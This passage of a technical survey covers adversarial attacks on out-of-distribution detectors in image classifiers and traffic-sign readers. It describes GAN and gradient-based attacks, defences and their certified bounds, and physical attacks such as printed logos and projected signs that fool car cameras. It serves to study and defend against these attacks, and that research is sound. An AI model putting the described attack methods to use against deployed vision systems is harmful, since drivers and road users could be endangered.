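Hu and Pang (2025), in *Fooling machine learning models*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Theirs had learned to produce human faces or cartoon faces. The attack changes the random numbers instead of the pixels:

1. Generate a face from the current numbers.
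2. Measure how far the classifier's output is from the output the attacker wants, such as "stop".
3. Adjust the numbers to reduce the difference, and repeat.

With full access the attacker uses gradients for the adjustment. With query access the attacker uses a search method that needs only the classifier's outputs, and may send up to 25,000 queries. These are the results for faces and a classifier of 43 German traffic signs. An attack succeeds only if the face passes the detector and gets the chosen label:

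| Defence | Miss rate, unmodified OOD images | Attack success, full access | Attack success, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 91.9% |
| ODIN | 8.5% | 93.7% | 37.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.002% | 73.3% | 7.4% |
| ATOM | 0.016% | 59.3% | 0.9% |

A developer who tested outlier exposure or ATOM only on unmodified images would have thought the system almost perfect. But an attacker who could only query the model succeeded against ATOM in just 4 of 430 attempts. The images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, and each sign was the target of just ten attempts.

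Without a detector, the budget made little difference to an attacker with full access, since ordinary PGD, starting from faces and limited to 8/255, succeeded 99.3% of the time. The budget mattered much more when the attacker could only query the model, where the best of four budget-limited attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time, against 91.9% for the GAN. Hu and Pang ran the rival attacks with their suggested settings, which may not have suited the task, but the gap is wide. A test with a budget can therefore greatly underestimate how often the kind of attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues consider realistic would succeed.

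Some of the full-access figures are probably too low. Against outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, attacks with cartoon faces succeeded 13% of the time with full access and 63% with queries alone. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker limited to queries can, so Gilmer and colleagues treat this pattern, which they call "hardness inversion", as a sign of a weak test. Changing the optimiser also raised the success rate of attacks on ATOM from 86% to 99% on CIFAR-10.

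A GAN usually produces a picture that is still a face, so it is clear whether the system should reject it. But it can fail to do so when an attacker searches for unusual settings. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* reports that such a search sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic image. The noise still counted as out-of-distribution, so the test remained valid.

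Detectors that rely on a network's features have a related weakness. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) describes how to give a chest X-ray or an image of random noise almost the same features as a picture of Santa Claus. Any score computed from those features alone will then be almost the same as the score for the Santa Claus picture.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

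Without a budget, an attacker can also go far from anything in the training set. Hein and colleagues' theorem applies there: multiplying an input x by a large enough number α almost always brings a ReLU network's confidence close to 1. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line, and the proof follows that line through the network's linear regions:

1. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it. The line from x therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
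2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed and ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is the slope, the rate at which the logit grows with α.
3. One class, k*, almost always has a larger slope than all the others. The exceptions are inputs for which two classes tie exactly. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical vₖ in any region, because they would then always tie.
4. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the exponential of the winning logit gives the probability of k* as 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α⟨vₖ − vₖ*, x⟩ + aₖ − aₖ*)), where the sum runs over the other classes. Each slope difference is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to 0 and the probability approaches 1.

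Suppose the sign reader's three logits have slopes of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 in the last region, and constants of 0. At α = 1 the largest probability is 48%. At α = 10 it is 99.2%, although the image contains no new evidence of a sign.

Pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit in a real image. Hein and colleagues tested whether this prevents the problem. They brightened random noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence, which requires no gradients, then cut every value back to the allowed range. On each of four datasets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. For CIFAR-10 the median brightening factor was 8.1, at which about 88% of the values in uniform noise reach the maximum, so a typical image would be mostly white. After they trained the networks to be unsure about attacked noise, the share above 95% fell to between 0% and 3.4%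 on three datasets, but only to 50.2% on the fourth, which contains house numbers.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed the problem at large distances by changing the architecture. A second network estimates the probability q that the input is in-distribution, and the system gives each of the K classes the probability

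q × (classifier's probability) + (1 − q) / K.

The second network's last hidden layer outputs only zeros or positive numbers, and all the weights that follow it are negative. As the input grows, at least one of those numbers generally grows without limit, which pushes q towards 0 and every class's probability towards 1/K, or 33% each for the sign reader. This result covers only inputs very far away, so the system could still accept a logo or a face.

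### Why researchers keep a budget

The attacker may need to keep some of the original image's content. A company that wants its logo to trigger a response from passing cars needs people to recognise the logo, and an artist's poster has to remain presentable. This is a good reason to limit changes to the image, but not necessarily to a few intensity levels per pixel. The poster could still be presentable with a new border, a different background or a pattern in one corner.

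A stronger reason is that, with a small budget, nobody has to look at an altered image to know the correct answer. If 8/255 is too little to turn a logo into a road sign, the system should reject every version altered within that limit, and a program can test thousands of them. With free-form changes, someone has to check that each image still shows no sign. Gilmer and colleagues report that early researchers on adversarial examples intended the budget as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other attacks. They add that the solutions mostly have not.

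A budget also makes scores more useful for comparing detectors. Meinke and colleagues point out that if the attacker could use any OOD input, a single one with very high confidence would bring a detector's worst-case AUROC close to zero, so nearly all detectors would look equally bad. With a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), an attack on images of house numbers cut the AUROC of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 93.8% to 0.3%, while some of the specially trained detectors stayed above 50%.

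Supporters of a budget can add that unaltered OOD inputs are not much use to an attacker, because the model is usually less confident in them and picks a label the attacker did not choose. Confidence is lower on average, but often not low enough for the model to reject the inputs. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 images. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers and 72% of the CIFAR-100 images.

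Getting an image accepted under a particular label is harder than getting it accepted at all, but an attacker can try many images. ODIN has a miss rate of 8.5% on Hu and Pang's traffic signs. If the accepted images were spread evenly over the 43 signs, about one unmodified image in 500 would pass as a stop sign. With the 0.002% miss rate of outlier exposure, it would be one in two million. An attacker therefore gains more from modifying images when the detector is better at rejecting unmodified ones.

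An attacker may need only one success. Ian Goodfellow, who co-authored Gilmer and colleagues' paper but disagrees with the others on how to count errors, argues that the number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less than whether attackers can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

Resisting attacks within a perturbation limit therefore makes sense as a minimum requirement. A detector that accepts a logo after a change of 1/255 will also fail against an attacker with more freedom, but one that withstands changes of 8/255 may still accept a generated face.

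### What a threat model has to specify

A threat model is a description of the attacker that a defence is meant to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend describing the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to the whole system and not only the model. For a system that should reject some inputs, that means answering these questions:

- What can the attacker submit? It might be any digital file, or only an object that a camera will film from a moving car. The number of attempts before someone notices or blocks the attacker also matters.
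- What can the attacker change, and what has to stay the same? The answer might be a pixel budget, a recognisable logo, an appearance that does not make people suspicious, or nothing beyond the fact that the system should reject the input.
- What does the attacker know? An attacker may have the model's gradients, its scores, only its labels, or no feedback at all, and may or may not know that there is a detector.
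- What does the attacker gain? Some attackers need a particular label, while others only need the system to accept an input or to reject a genuine one. The gain might be a car that brakes or, in health care, a payment that depends on the diagnosis, and there may be a cheaper way to get it.

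## Can a detector keep rejecting under attack?

People are good at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, and a change of 8/255 per pixel barely alters what they see. A detector that keeps rejecting under such an attack must therefore be possible, but it is less clear that anyone knows how to build one. Developers could fix the weakness if more varied training data and some extra computation were enough, but it will last if every defence reduces accuracy or fails on images its developers left out. So far, defences have made progress against small changes to small images, but none gives complete protection without reducing accuracy or adding a lot of computation.

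### Training on attacked OOD images

The obvious remedy is to extend adversarial training to inputs the model should reject. Sehwag and colleagues gave their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network a "background" class for attacked out-of-distribution images. The success rate of attacks starting from ImageNet pictures fell from 44.9% to 7.4%.

Chen and colleagues kept the original classes and trained the network to be unsure about OOD images instead. Their method, ALOE, minimises

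average over in-distribution (x, y) of max −log p_y(x + δ) + λ × average over OOD x of max H(x + δ),

where each maximum runs over the changes δ within the budget, p_y is the probability of the correct class, and λ sets the balance. H is the cross-entropy between an even split over the classes and the network's probabilities, or −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ for K classes. For a sign reader with three classes, H is 1.10 when each class gets 33% and 3.08 when one class gets 98% and the others 1% each.

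The first term is ordinary adversarial training, which protects signs. The second protects against logos that an attacker has altered to look familiar. ATOM, a related method that searches a large collection for useful OOD examples, attacks only the OOD images during training, so nothing in the training discourages false rejections.

Chen and colleagues first showed that existing detectors were fragile. Outlier exposure trains a network to be unsure about unaltered OOD images, but on CIFAR-10 an attack with a budget of only 1/255 raised its false-positive rate by 95.5 points. ALOE improved the AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 points on CIFAR-100. It also did better than two simpler versions, one that used no OOD images and one that left them unattacked. But these gains were measured at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

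### What happened at the usual budget

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, retrained the main defences for a budget of 8/255 and attacked them end to end with that budget. They averaged the results over eight OOD datasets, from handwritten digits to flowers. These are some of the AUROC figures for CIFAR-10:

| Detector | No attack | False-rejection attack | OOD attack | Both at once |
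|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, largest probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

HAT is a form of adversarial training that uses only in-distribution images. ATD is Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method. Under both attacks at once, every earlier detector did worse than guessing. The best of them, HAT with a different scoring function, reached 41.5%.

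The worse-than-guessing results in the last column come from a very hard test. The attacker lowers the scores of genuine images and raises those of OOD images, which effectively doubles the budget, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues note. Under the OOD attack alone, ALOE and HAT stayed above 50%. HAT did slightly better than ALOE, even though only ALOE trains on attacked OOD images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues saw the same pattern with TRADES, so the HAT result is further evidence that some robustness carries over from in-distribution training.

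Earlier tests had missed these failures partly because they attacked the wrong component. OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with denoising layers, was originally tested only against attacks on its classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the classifier, its accuracy fell to 41.9%, but the detector's AUROC was still 81.3%. When they attacked the detector instead, the AUROC fell to 54.4%, while the classifier's accuracy was still 77.7%. A test of one component is therefore weak evidence about the other, even within a single network.

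Results for the same defence also vary a lot between research groups. ATOM's AUROC under an OOD attack on CIFAR-10 was 64.6% in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' tests and 44.7% in the table above. Meinke and colleagues retrained it and measured only 20% to 24% on three sets of photographs, with an attack budget less than a third as large. The groups used different networks, OOD images and attacks, but Meinke and colleagues also found that training ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes almost no robustness. A developer who trains it once and tests it lightly could easily be misled about how robust it is.

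### Generating the missing examples

Any collection of OOD images leaves something out. ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, tries to fill the gaps with a generator, as in a GAN. The system has these parts:

1. A feature extractor, which is a HAT network without its last layer. It stays fixed.
2. A generator, which turns random numbers into artificial features. Azizmalayeri and colleagues chose features over whole images because they are easier to generate.
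3. A discriminator, which estimates the probability D that a set of features came from an in-distribution image. D is the confidence score.

Training raises the discriminator's score D on attacked CIFAR-10 images and lowers it on attacked photographs of food and on the generator's output. The generator adjusts its features to make D as high as possible. Because its output is already designed to fool the discriminator, attacking it further did not help, Azizmalayeri and colleagues found.

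Most of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. Under both attacks at once, ATD's AUROC was 69.3%. It fell to 51.1% without attacks in the discriminator's training, and to 2.9% with an ordinary feature extractor in place of HAT. A good rejection rule helps little if an attacker can freely change the features extracted from an input.

ATD also performs worse on near OOD images than its averages show. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and only CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, measured an AUROC for ATD of 82.0% before an attack and 37.1% after it. They point out that the original average included sets such as handwritten digits, which are very different from CIFAR-10. With the two datasets swapped, the AUROC was 57.5% before an attack and 12.1% after it.

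A two-dimensional example from Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggests a trade-off between resisting attacks on in-distribution inputs and resisting attacks on OOD inputs. Attacking the OOD points during training pulled the boundary tightly around the in-distribution points, which made false rejections easier to cause. Attacking the in-distribution points instead pushed the boundary outwards. Training on both attacks gave a compromise, with wide margins only where no OOD points were nearby.

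### Proving that confidence stays low

All the figures so far depend on the strength of the attack, and detectors of this kind are unusually hard to attack well. Training makes the network's output nearly flat around OOD images. Where it is completely flat, the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if a region of high confidence is a small step away. Meinke and colleagues therefore started PGD from several versions of each image, including one with reduced contrast, and added an attack that needs no gradients.

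*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) gives a certified guarantee for OOD images that does not depend on running attacks. Its method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which starts with a range for every pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes the range of every unit layer by layer. To find the top of a unit's range, it uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights.

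Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9, and its lowest is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the next layer receives a value between 0 and 0.9.

At the last layer, the method computes an upper limit uₖₗ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence anywhere within the budget is then at most

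maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ),

where uₖₖ is 0. If no logit of the sign reader can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 2e⁻¹), or 58%. A threshold of 0.9 would reject every version of the logo within the budget. If the limit were 4, the bound would be 96% and would prove nothing useful.

The bound tends to be too high because the method treats each unit's range as independent, although the units can't all reach their extremes at once. The excess grows from layer to layer, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network. Training lowers the largest uₖₗ on a collection of OOD images. For CIFAR-10, this collection contained some pictures of the ten classes, and forcing low confidence on them made the network less confident on genuine images too. A version called GOOD-80 therefore applies the bound only to the 80% of OOD images in each batch where the bound is already lowest.

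GOOD-80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of the same design. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was guaranteed to be at least 42.3% under any attack within the budget. For a network trained on house numbers, the guarantee was at least 97.3% on each of four OOD datasets. A digit classifier had a guarantee of only 3.3% on handwritten letters, even though its AUROC on unaltered letters was 99.0%. The budget for digits was 0.3, which may be enough to make some letters look like digits.

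Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an earlier network that was certified to resist misclassification attacks of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and had an accuracy of 71.2%. Certifying that logos stay rejected seems to reduce accuracy much less than certifying that signs keep their labels, because the network can stay sensitive to fine detail in genuine images. The tradeoff is that GOOD offers no protection against misclassification or false rejection.

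### Certifying a second network

A shallow network still limits accuracy. Meinke and colleagues avoided this with ProoD, their two-network system that also stays unsure far from the training data. A small network estimates q, the probability that an image is in-distribution, and only that network needs a certificate. If q cannot exceed q_max within the budget, the system's confidence is at most

1/K + q_max × (K − 1)/K.

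For a sign reader with three classes and a q_max of 0.4, the overall confidence that a logo is a stop sign can't exceed 60%, even if the attacker has made the classifier completely certain that it is one. The developer can therefore use a classifier of any depth.

Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. These are the results for house numbers as the OOD images:

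| System | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GOOD-80, retrained | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD's small network alone | – | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ProoD barely reduces accuracy. The small network performs poorly as a detector on unaltered images, but the classifier compensates because its own training includes outlier exposure. An attack can defeat the classifier's part of the defence, leaving only the small network's modest protection. ProoD's results under attack nearly match its guaranteed results, so there is little doubt about its true robustness. For GOOD-80 the gap is 33 points, so either the attack was too weak or the bound was too loose.

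These guarantees fall far short of what a deployed system needs. The perturbation budget is less than a third of 8/255, although Meinke and colleagues report that some of the guarantee still holds at 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the guaranteed AUROC on house numbers was only 19.7%. More seriously, they found that no method of the time, including theirs, could give a useful bound on the false-positive rate under attack. At a threshold that accepts 95% of signs, nobody could rule out that nearly every altered logo would pass.

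### Pulling altered features back

AROS, from Mirzaei and Mathis, is designed to undo the attacker's change inside the network. An adversarially trained feature extractor feeds a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer in which the features z change over time according to dz/dt = h(z), where h is a small trained network. The features stop changing at an equilibrium, where h(z) = 0.

For example, if a single feature z follows dz/dt = −2(z − 3), the equilibrium is z = 3, and an image that starts there stays there. If an attacker moves it to 3.1, the difference shrinks by a factor of e⁻² per unit of time and is below 0.002 after two units. An equilibrium with this property is called Lyapunov stable. With many features, stability depends on the matrix of derivatives of h. Small displacements die away if every diagonal entry is negative and its magnitude exceeds the combined magnitudes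 of the other entries in its row.

Mirzaei and Mathis add penalties to the training loss to encourage this structure, with separate equilibria for in-distribution and OOD features. They fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class and draw artificial OOD features from regions where its density is very low, rather than using OOD images.

The theorem covers only small displacements of the features. An attacker who pushes a logo's features far enough will move them into the region where the layer carries them to the in-distribution equilibrium. The penalties encourage stability but don't guarantee it for a given image, so AROS has no certified budget.

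Its results are nevertheless far better than those of earlier methods. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked the in-distribution and OOD images together with a budget of 8/255, using PGD with 1,000 steps and two versions of AutoAttack. These are the AUROC figures with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images:

| Detector | No attack | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
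| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 11.5% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 34.8% |
| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 76.4% |

On ImageNet, with textures as the OOD images, an attack with a budget of 4/255 reduced AROS from 78.3% to 69.2%. AROS was also more robust than ATOM to random, non-adversarial image noise, which reduced AROS from 88.2% to 84.3% and ATOM from 94.2% to 57.3%.

One of Mirzaei and Mathis's own tests suggests caution about AROS's robustness. When they replaced the adversarially trained feature extractor with an ordinary one, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under PGD. The same replacement left ATD with 2.9%, although the tests used different OOD images. An ordinary extractor should let an attacker give a logo nearly the same features as a genuine image, and no later layer could distinguish them. Either the stable layer provides more protection than the theory explains, or PGD has difficulty getting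 useful gradients through it. AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A direct check would ignore the stable layer and optimise the logo until its features match those of a genuine photograph.

### A defence that attacks seem to improve

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) addresses a problem with adversarial training, where attacked images make the training loss so uneven that a tiny change in the network's weights can raise it sharply. Its method, SaGD, trains the network toward weights where the loss is flatter. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The network places its features on two curved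 surfaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and the confidence score is a nearest-neighbour distance. Like AROS, SaGD needs no OOD images in training.

On CIFAR-10, with six OOD datasets, SaGD's AUROC fell only from 95.8% to 94.7% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, it rose from 87.3% to 88.1%, so the attack was probably not aimed at the detector. Li and colleagues took their attacks from a general toolbox and ran them for ten steps. In the same tests, a nearest-neighbour detector with no adversarial training kept an AUROC of 78.5% under PGD, whereas end-to-end attacks at that budget bring most undefended detectors close to zero. The results show that SaGD handles images altered to fool a classifier, but they are weak evidence that it would keep rejecting a logo altered to lower SaGD's distance score.

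### The median and spread of noisy scores

Retraining a large network is expensive, and a developer who buys a finished model may not be able to do it. ROSS, from Stoica and colleagues, works with an existing classifier and an existing confidence score. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all. It then takes the median score, m, and the typical distance of the scores from that median, s. The final score is

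min(T, m) + max(0, m − T) × (1 + λ/s),

where T is the value that 95% of genuine images exceed and λ is 0.05. Images with a median above T get a bonus, which is larger when the noise hardly changes their score.

Suppose T is 0.80 and a stop sign and a logo both have a median of 0.90. If the spread is 0.01 for the sign and 0.05 for the logo, their final scores are 1.40 and 1.00, so the detector can now distinguish them. But the bonus never moves an image across T. A system that uses T as its threshold, and so accepts 95% of genuine images, would accept the same images without the bonus, which means all of the protection at that threshold comes from the median.

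Under an OOD attack of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS raised the AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7% for the largest softmax probability, and from 17.9% to 58.8% for a score based on the distance to the decision boundaries. On CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC of the distance-based score from 11.0% to 44.7%. ROSS took about 1.2 times as long as computing a single score, because a graphics card can process the copies together.

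The amount of noise sets a trade-off. These are the figures for an entropy-based score on CIFAR-10, where the noise level is the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Noise level | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, OOD attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

The detector in the last row hardly worked even before the attack, so the small change under attack is not evidence of robustness. The rise from 4% to 52.7% only brings the score to about the level of guessing, which is 50%, and the miss rate that Stoica and colleagues report alongside it is still 89.8%.

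Stoica and colleagues did not adapt their main attacks to the random noise. The attacks raised the image's ordinary score, and ROSS then scored the result. An adapted attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies to raise the median itself. Stoica and colleagues tried this once, with five copies and a budget of 4/255, and it worked slightly less well than the ordinary attack. The noise may have been too weak for averaging to help, since they cite earlier research in which it helped only when the noise was much stronger. But five copies give a rough estimate of the gradient, and an attacker with full access could use hundreds. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and say that adversarially trained detectors may do better against stronger attacks.

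### Sixteen detectors and a different question

ROSS is one of many detectors that developers can add after training. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 of them on images attacked to change the classifier's label, and judged all 16 inadequate. Only two, both based on the Mahalanobis distance, worked even partly. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the plain Mahalanobis score separated PGD images from clean ones with an AUROC of 99.95%, while the energy score's AUROC was 0.1%. But against the single-step fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, the Mahalanobis score was close to guessing, at 53% and 49%.

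None of these attacks starts from a logo, so the study does not measure how well the detectors resist OOD attacks. It also counts rejecting an altered stop sign as a success, whereas ALOE learns to accept one. The study does show that none of the 16 detects altered images in general, so a developer can't rely on one to detect an OOD attack from the traces it leaves in the image.

### What vision-language models change

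CLIP and similar models learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, so an image unlike anything in a sign reader's training data may resemble many in theirs. A developer can also write captions for things the system should reject, such as "a company logo". This helps make up for missing OOD examples, at least for unaltered images, but it doesn't by itself stop an attacker from changing the image's features. If the system uses a public model, the attacker can also download it and compute gradients.

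Researchers have attacked such detectors end to end. Fort had already pushed a CLIP detector's AUROC below 10% with a change of 1/255. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked CATEX, a more recent detector built on CLIP, with a budget of 8/255. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 fell from 88.3% to 0.8%. On ImageNet, with textures as the OOD images and a budget of 4/255, its AUROC fell from 92.7% to 0.0%.

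Adversarial training also helps here. RODEO, which uses CLIP and trains on attacked OOD images, kept 37.8% on the CIFAR-100 images and 85.1% on pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes, where it did slightly better than AROS. The wide gap again suggests that images close to the training classes are the difficult ones.

These tests cover models that match images with captions, but not the larger models that answer questions in text, where a rejection might be a sentence such as "this is not a road sign". An attacker would need to change that sentence, and the system may have no single confidence score to target.

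### The strongest figures and a decisive test

The table compares the strongest results, but they come from tests of unequal difficulty:

| Method | Training data and OOD images | Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AROS | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Both sides, 8/255 | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| AROS | ImageNet, textures | Both sides, 4/255 | 78.3% | 69.2% |
| ATD | CIFAR-10, eight datasets | Both sides, 8/255 | 94.3% | 69.3% |
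| ROSS, boundary distance | CIFAR-10, six datasets | OOD only, 8/255 | 86.6% | 58.8% |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10, house numbers | OOD only, 2.6/255 | 98.3% | At least 53.3% |

AROS has the best result under attack, and only ProoD's result comes with a proof. AROS would still be hard to use as it stands, because its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 39.3% on CIFAR-100 images before the attack and 45.2% after it. The attack raises that rate only slightly, but AROS already gets about four in ten of the unaltered images wrong, so an attacker has little reason to alter them.

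A proof could show that a detector can keep rejecting under attack. If a system with ordinary accuracy had a certified miss rate of, say, 10% at 8/255 on near OOD images, vulnerability to OOD attacks of that size would be a training problem that developers knew how to fix. The certificate would have to hold at the threshold the system actually uses, and on OOD sources its developers had not seen.

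Without a proof, the best evidence would come from a public contest. Developers would release their finished detectors, including the weights, with fixed thresholds. Independent attackers would then choose the OOD images and design an attack for each detector. They would match features before the stable layer in AROS, average over hundreds of noisy copies in ROSS, and target the nearest-neighbour distance in SaGD. The organisers would publish the rates of misses and false rejections before and after the attacks. They would also repeat the attacks with much larger budgets, because an attack is faulty if its success rate does not approach 100% as the budget grows.

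The most informative test would measure how the miss rate changes when attackers use a kind of image that no developer trained on. A small rise would mean that training had taught the detectors something general about which inputs don't belong. If each new source of images fooled the detectors again, and further training helped only against that source, developers would have to plan for a lasting vulnerability to OOD attacks.

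## How realistic are the attacks in autonomous driving?

The experiments so far measured whether a network accepts an altered image. Safety on the road depends on whether the car then brakes, speeds up or misses a stop, and the car's other software, other sensors and driver also affect that.

### A missed stop and a false sign

A misclassification attack on a stop sign can send a car through a junction even if it fools the car for only part of the approach. In a simulated test in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car stopped correctly at an ordinary stop sign, but it braked late and drove past altered signs because they were harder to detect.

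An OOD attack makes the car respond to a sign that isn't there. A false stop sign, or a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway, could cause sudden braking and a rear-end collision. *bAdvertisement* (Nassi, Shams and colleagues, 2022) lists other possible aims, such as a false speed limit that makes cars drive too fast and a false no-entry sign that diverts traffic from a road.

A driver who is watching the road can brake for a stop sign that the car missed, provided people can still recognize the sign. If the car mistakes something else for a stop sign, the driver has no reason to intervene until the car is already braking, and the driver behind has even less warning. A driverless taxi may have nobody on board to correct either mistake.

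A road authority that inspects its signs may find stickers on one, but it would not find a logo that cars mistake for a stop sign, because the logo could be on a billboard, the back of a van or a pedestrian's T-shirt. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that such images do not break traffic regulations, whereas defacing a sign does. An attacker can also move the logo to another road.

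### The DARTS experiments

*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) was the first full study of OOD attacks on a sign reader. The system worked in two stages. The first used the Hough transform, a geometric method, to find circles in the camera image. The second shrank each circle to 32 by 32 pixels and passed it to a neural network trained on 43 types of German traffic sign. The system accepted a label only if the network's confidence was above a threshold.

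A change designed for one still image often stops working once someone prints it and films it from a moving car. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore optimised each change over many versions of the image that varied randomly in brightness, size and viewing angle. They also set a minimum strength for the change, because very faint patterns can disappear in printing.

They altered seven logos, each towards 20 randomly chosen traffic signs, which gave 140 images. The network assigned the chosen label to 85.7% of them, with a mean confidence of 0.975 when the attack succeeded. Under simulated viewing conditions the success rate was 65.1%. They also altered real signs to read as other signs, and filled shapes or words on blank coloured discs with whatever colours worked best:

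| Starting image | Still images | Simulated viewing | Still images, adversarially trained network | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic sign | 54.3% | 36.7% | 2.5% | 92.8% |
| Logo | 85.7% | 65.1% | 11.4% | 52.5% |
| Blank disc | – | – | 6.7% | 96.5% |

For the drive-by tests, the researchers picked two images of each kind that had done well in simulation, printed them as posters about 76 cm across and fixed them to a pole. A car with a camera behind the windscreen approached from 25 metres away at about 16 km/h. The success rate is the share of frames given the chosen label, counting only frames in which the first stage detected a sign.

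DARTS reports real-world success rates above 90% for OOD attacks, but only the blank discs reached that level. The rate for logos was 52.5%, close to the 56.6% in an earlier workshop paper, *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018). Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that one logo had a difficult target sign, while the altered signs had easy targets because the attack only had to turn one speed limit into another. Two posters of each kind are too few to show which attack works better on the road. The attack was also weaker without access to the network. When Sitawarin and colleagues ran the same videos through a second network, the better logo succeeded in 32.7% of frames.

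The results of adversarial training bear on whether OOD attacks are a separate threat. The training cut the success rate by 95% for altered signs and by 87% for logos, so most of the protection carried over to logos, as it did in the later CIFAR-10 tests. Logos still succeeded more than four times as often as altered signs, which Sitawarin and colleagues present as a weakness of the defence, but logos had also succeeded more often before the training.

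### Why unmodified logos did little harm

In an example from *Rogue Signs*, the network labelled an unmodified logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the system rejected it. After the attack, the network labelled the same logo "Stop" with a confidence of 1.0.

Labels for unmodified logos also changed with the background and the viewing angle. A car driving past one would get a series of different labels, most with low confidence. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that a system could ignore any object whose label keeps changing. This check is useful because a confidence threshold alone would not stop the blank discs, which got arbitrary labels with high confidence even before the attack. A strict version might also have stopped the printed logos, since they got some other label in almost half of the frames.

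Some commercial systems seem to be less strict about what they accept. Nassi, Shams and colleagues cite a Tesla that slowed to a stop for a Burger King sign and another that tried to slow down because it mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. They tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that displays warnings but does not control the car. It accepted projected signs in the wrong colours, and even signs projected onto the leaves of a tree.

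They then took a lottery advert that showed winning numbers in circles, changed a 35 to a 30 and attached the advert to the back of a car. The device displayed a 30 km/h limit, and also a 50 km/h limit that came from a number in the original advert. An ordinary advert can therefore cause a false speed limit without any attack, at least on a device that relies mainly on shape.

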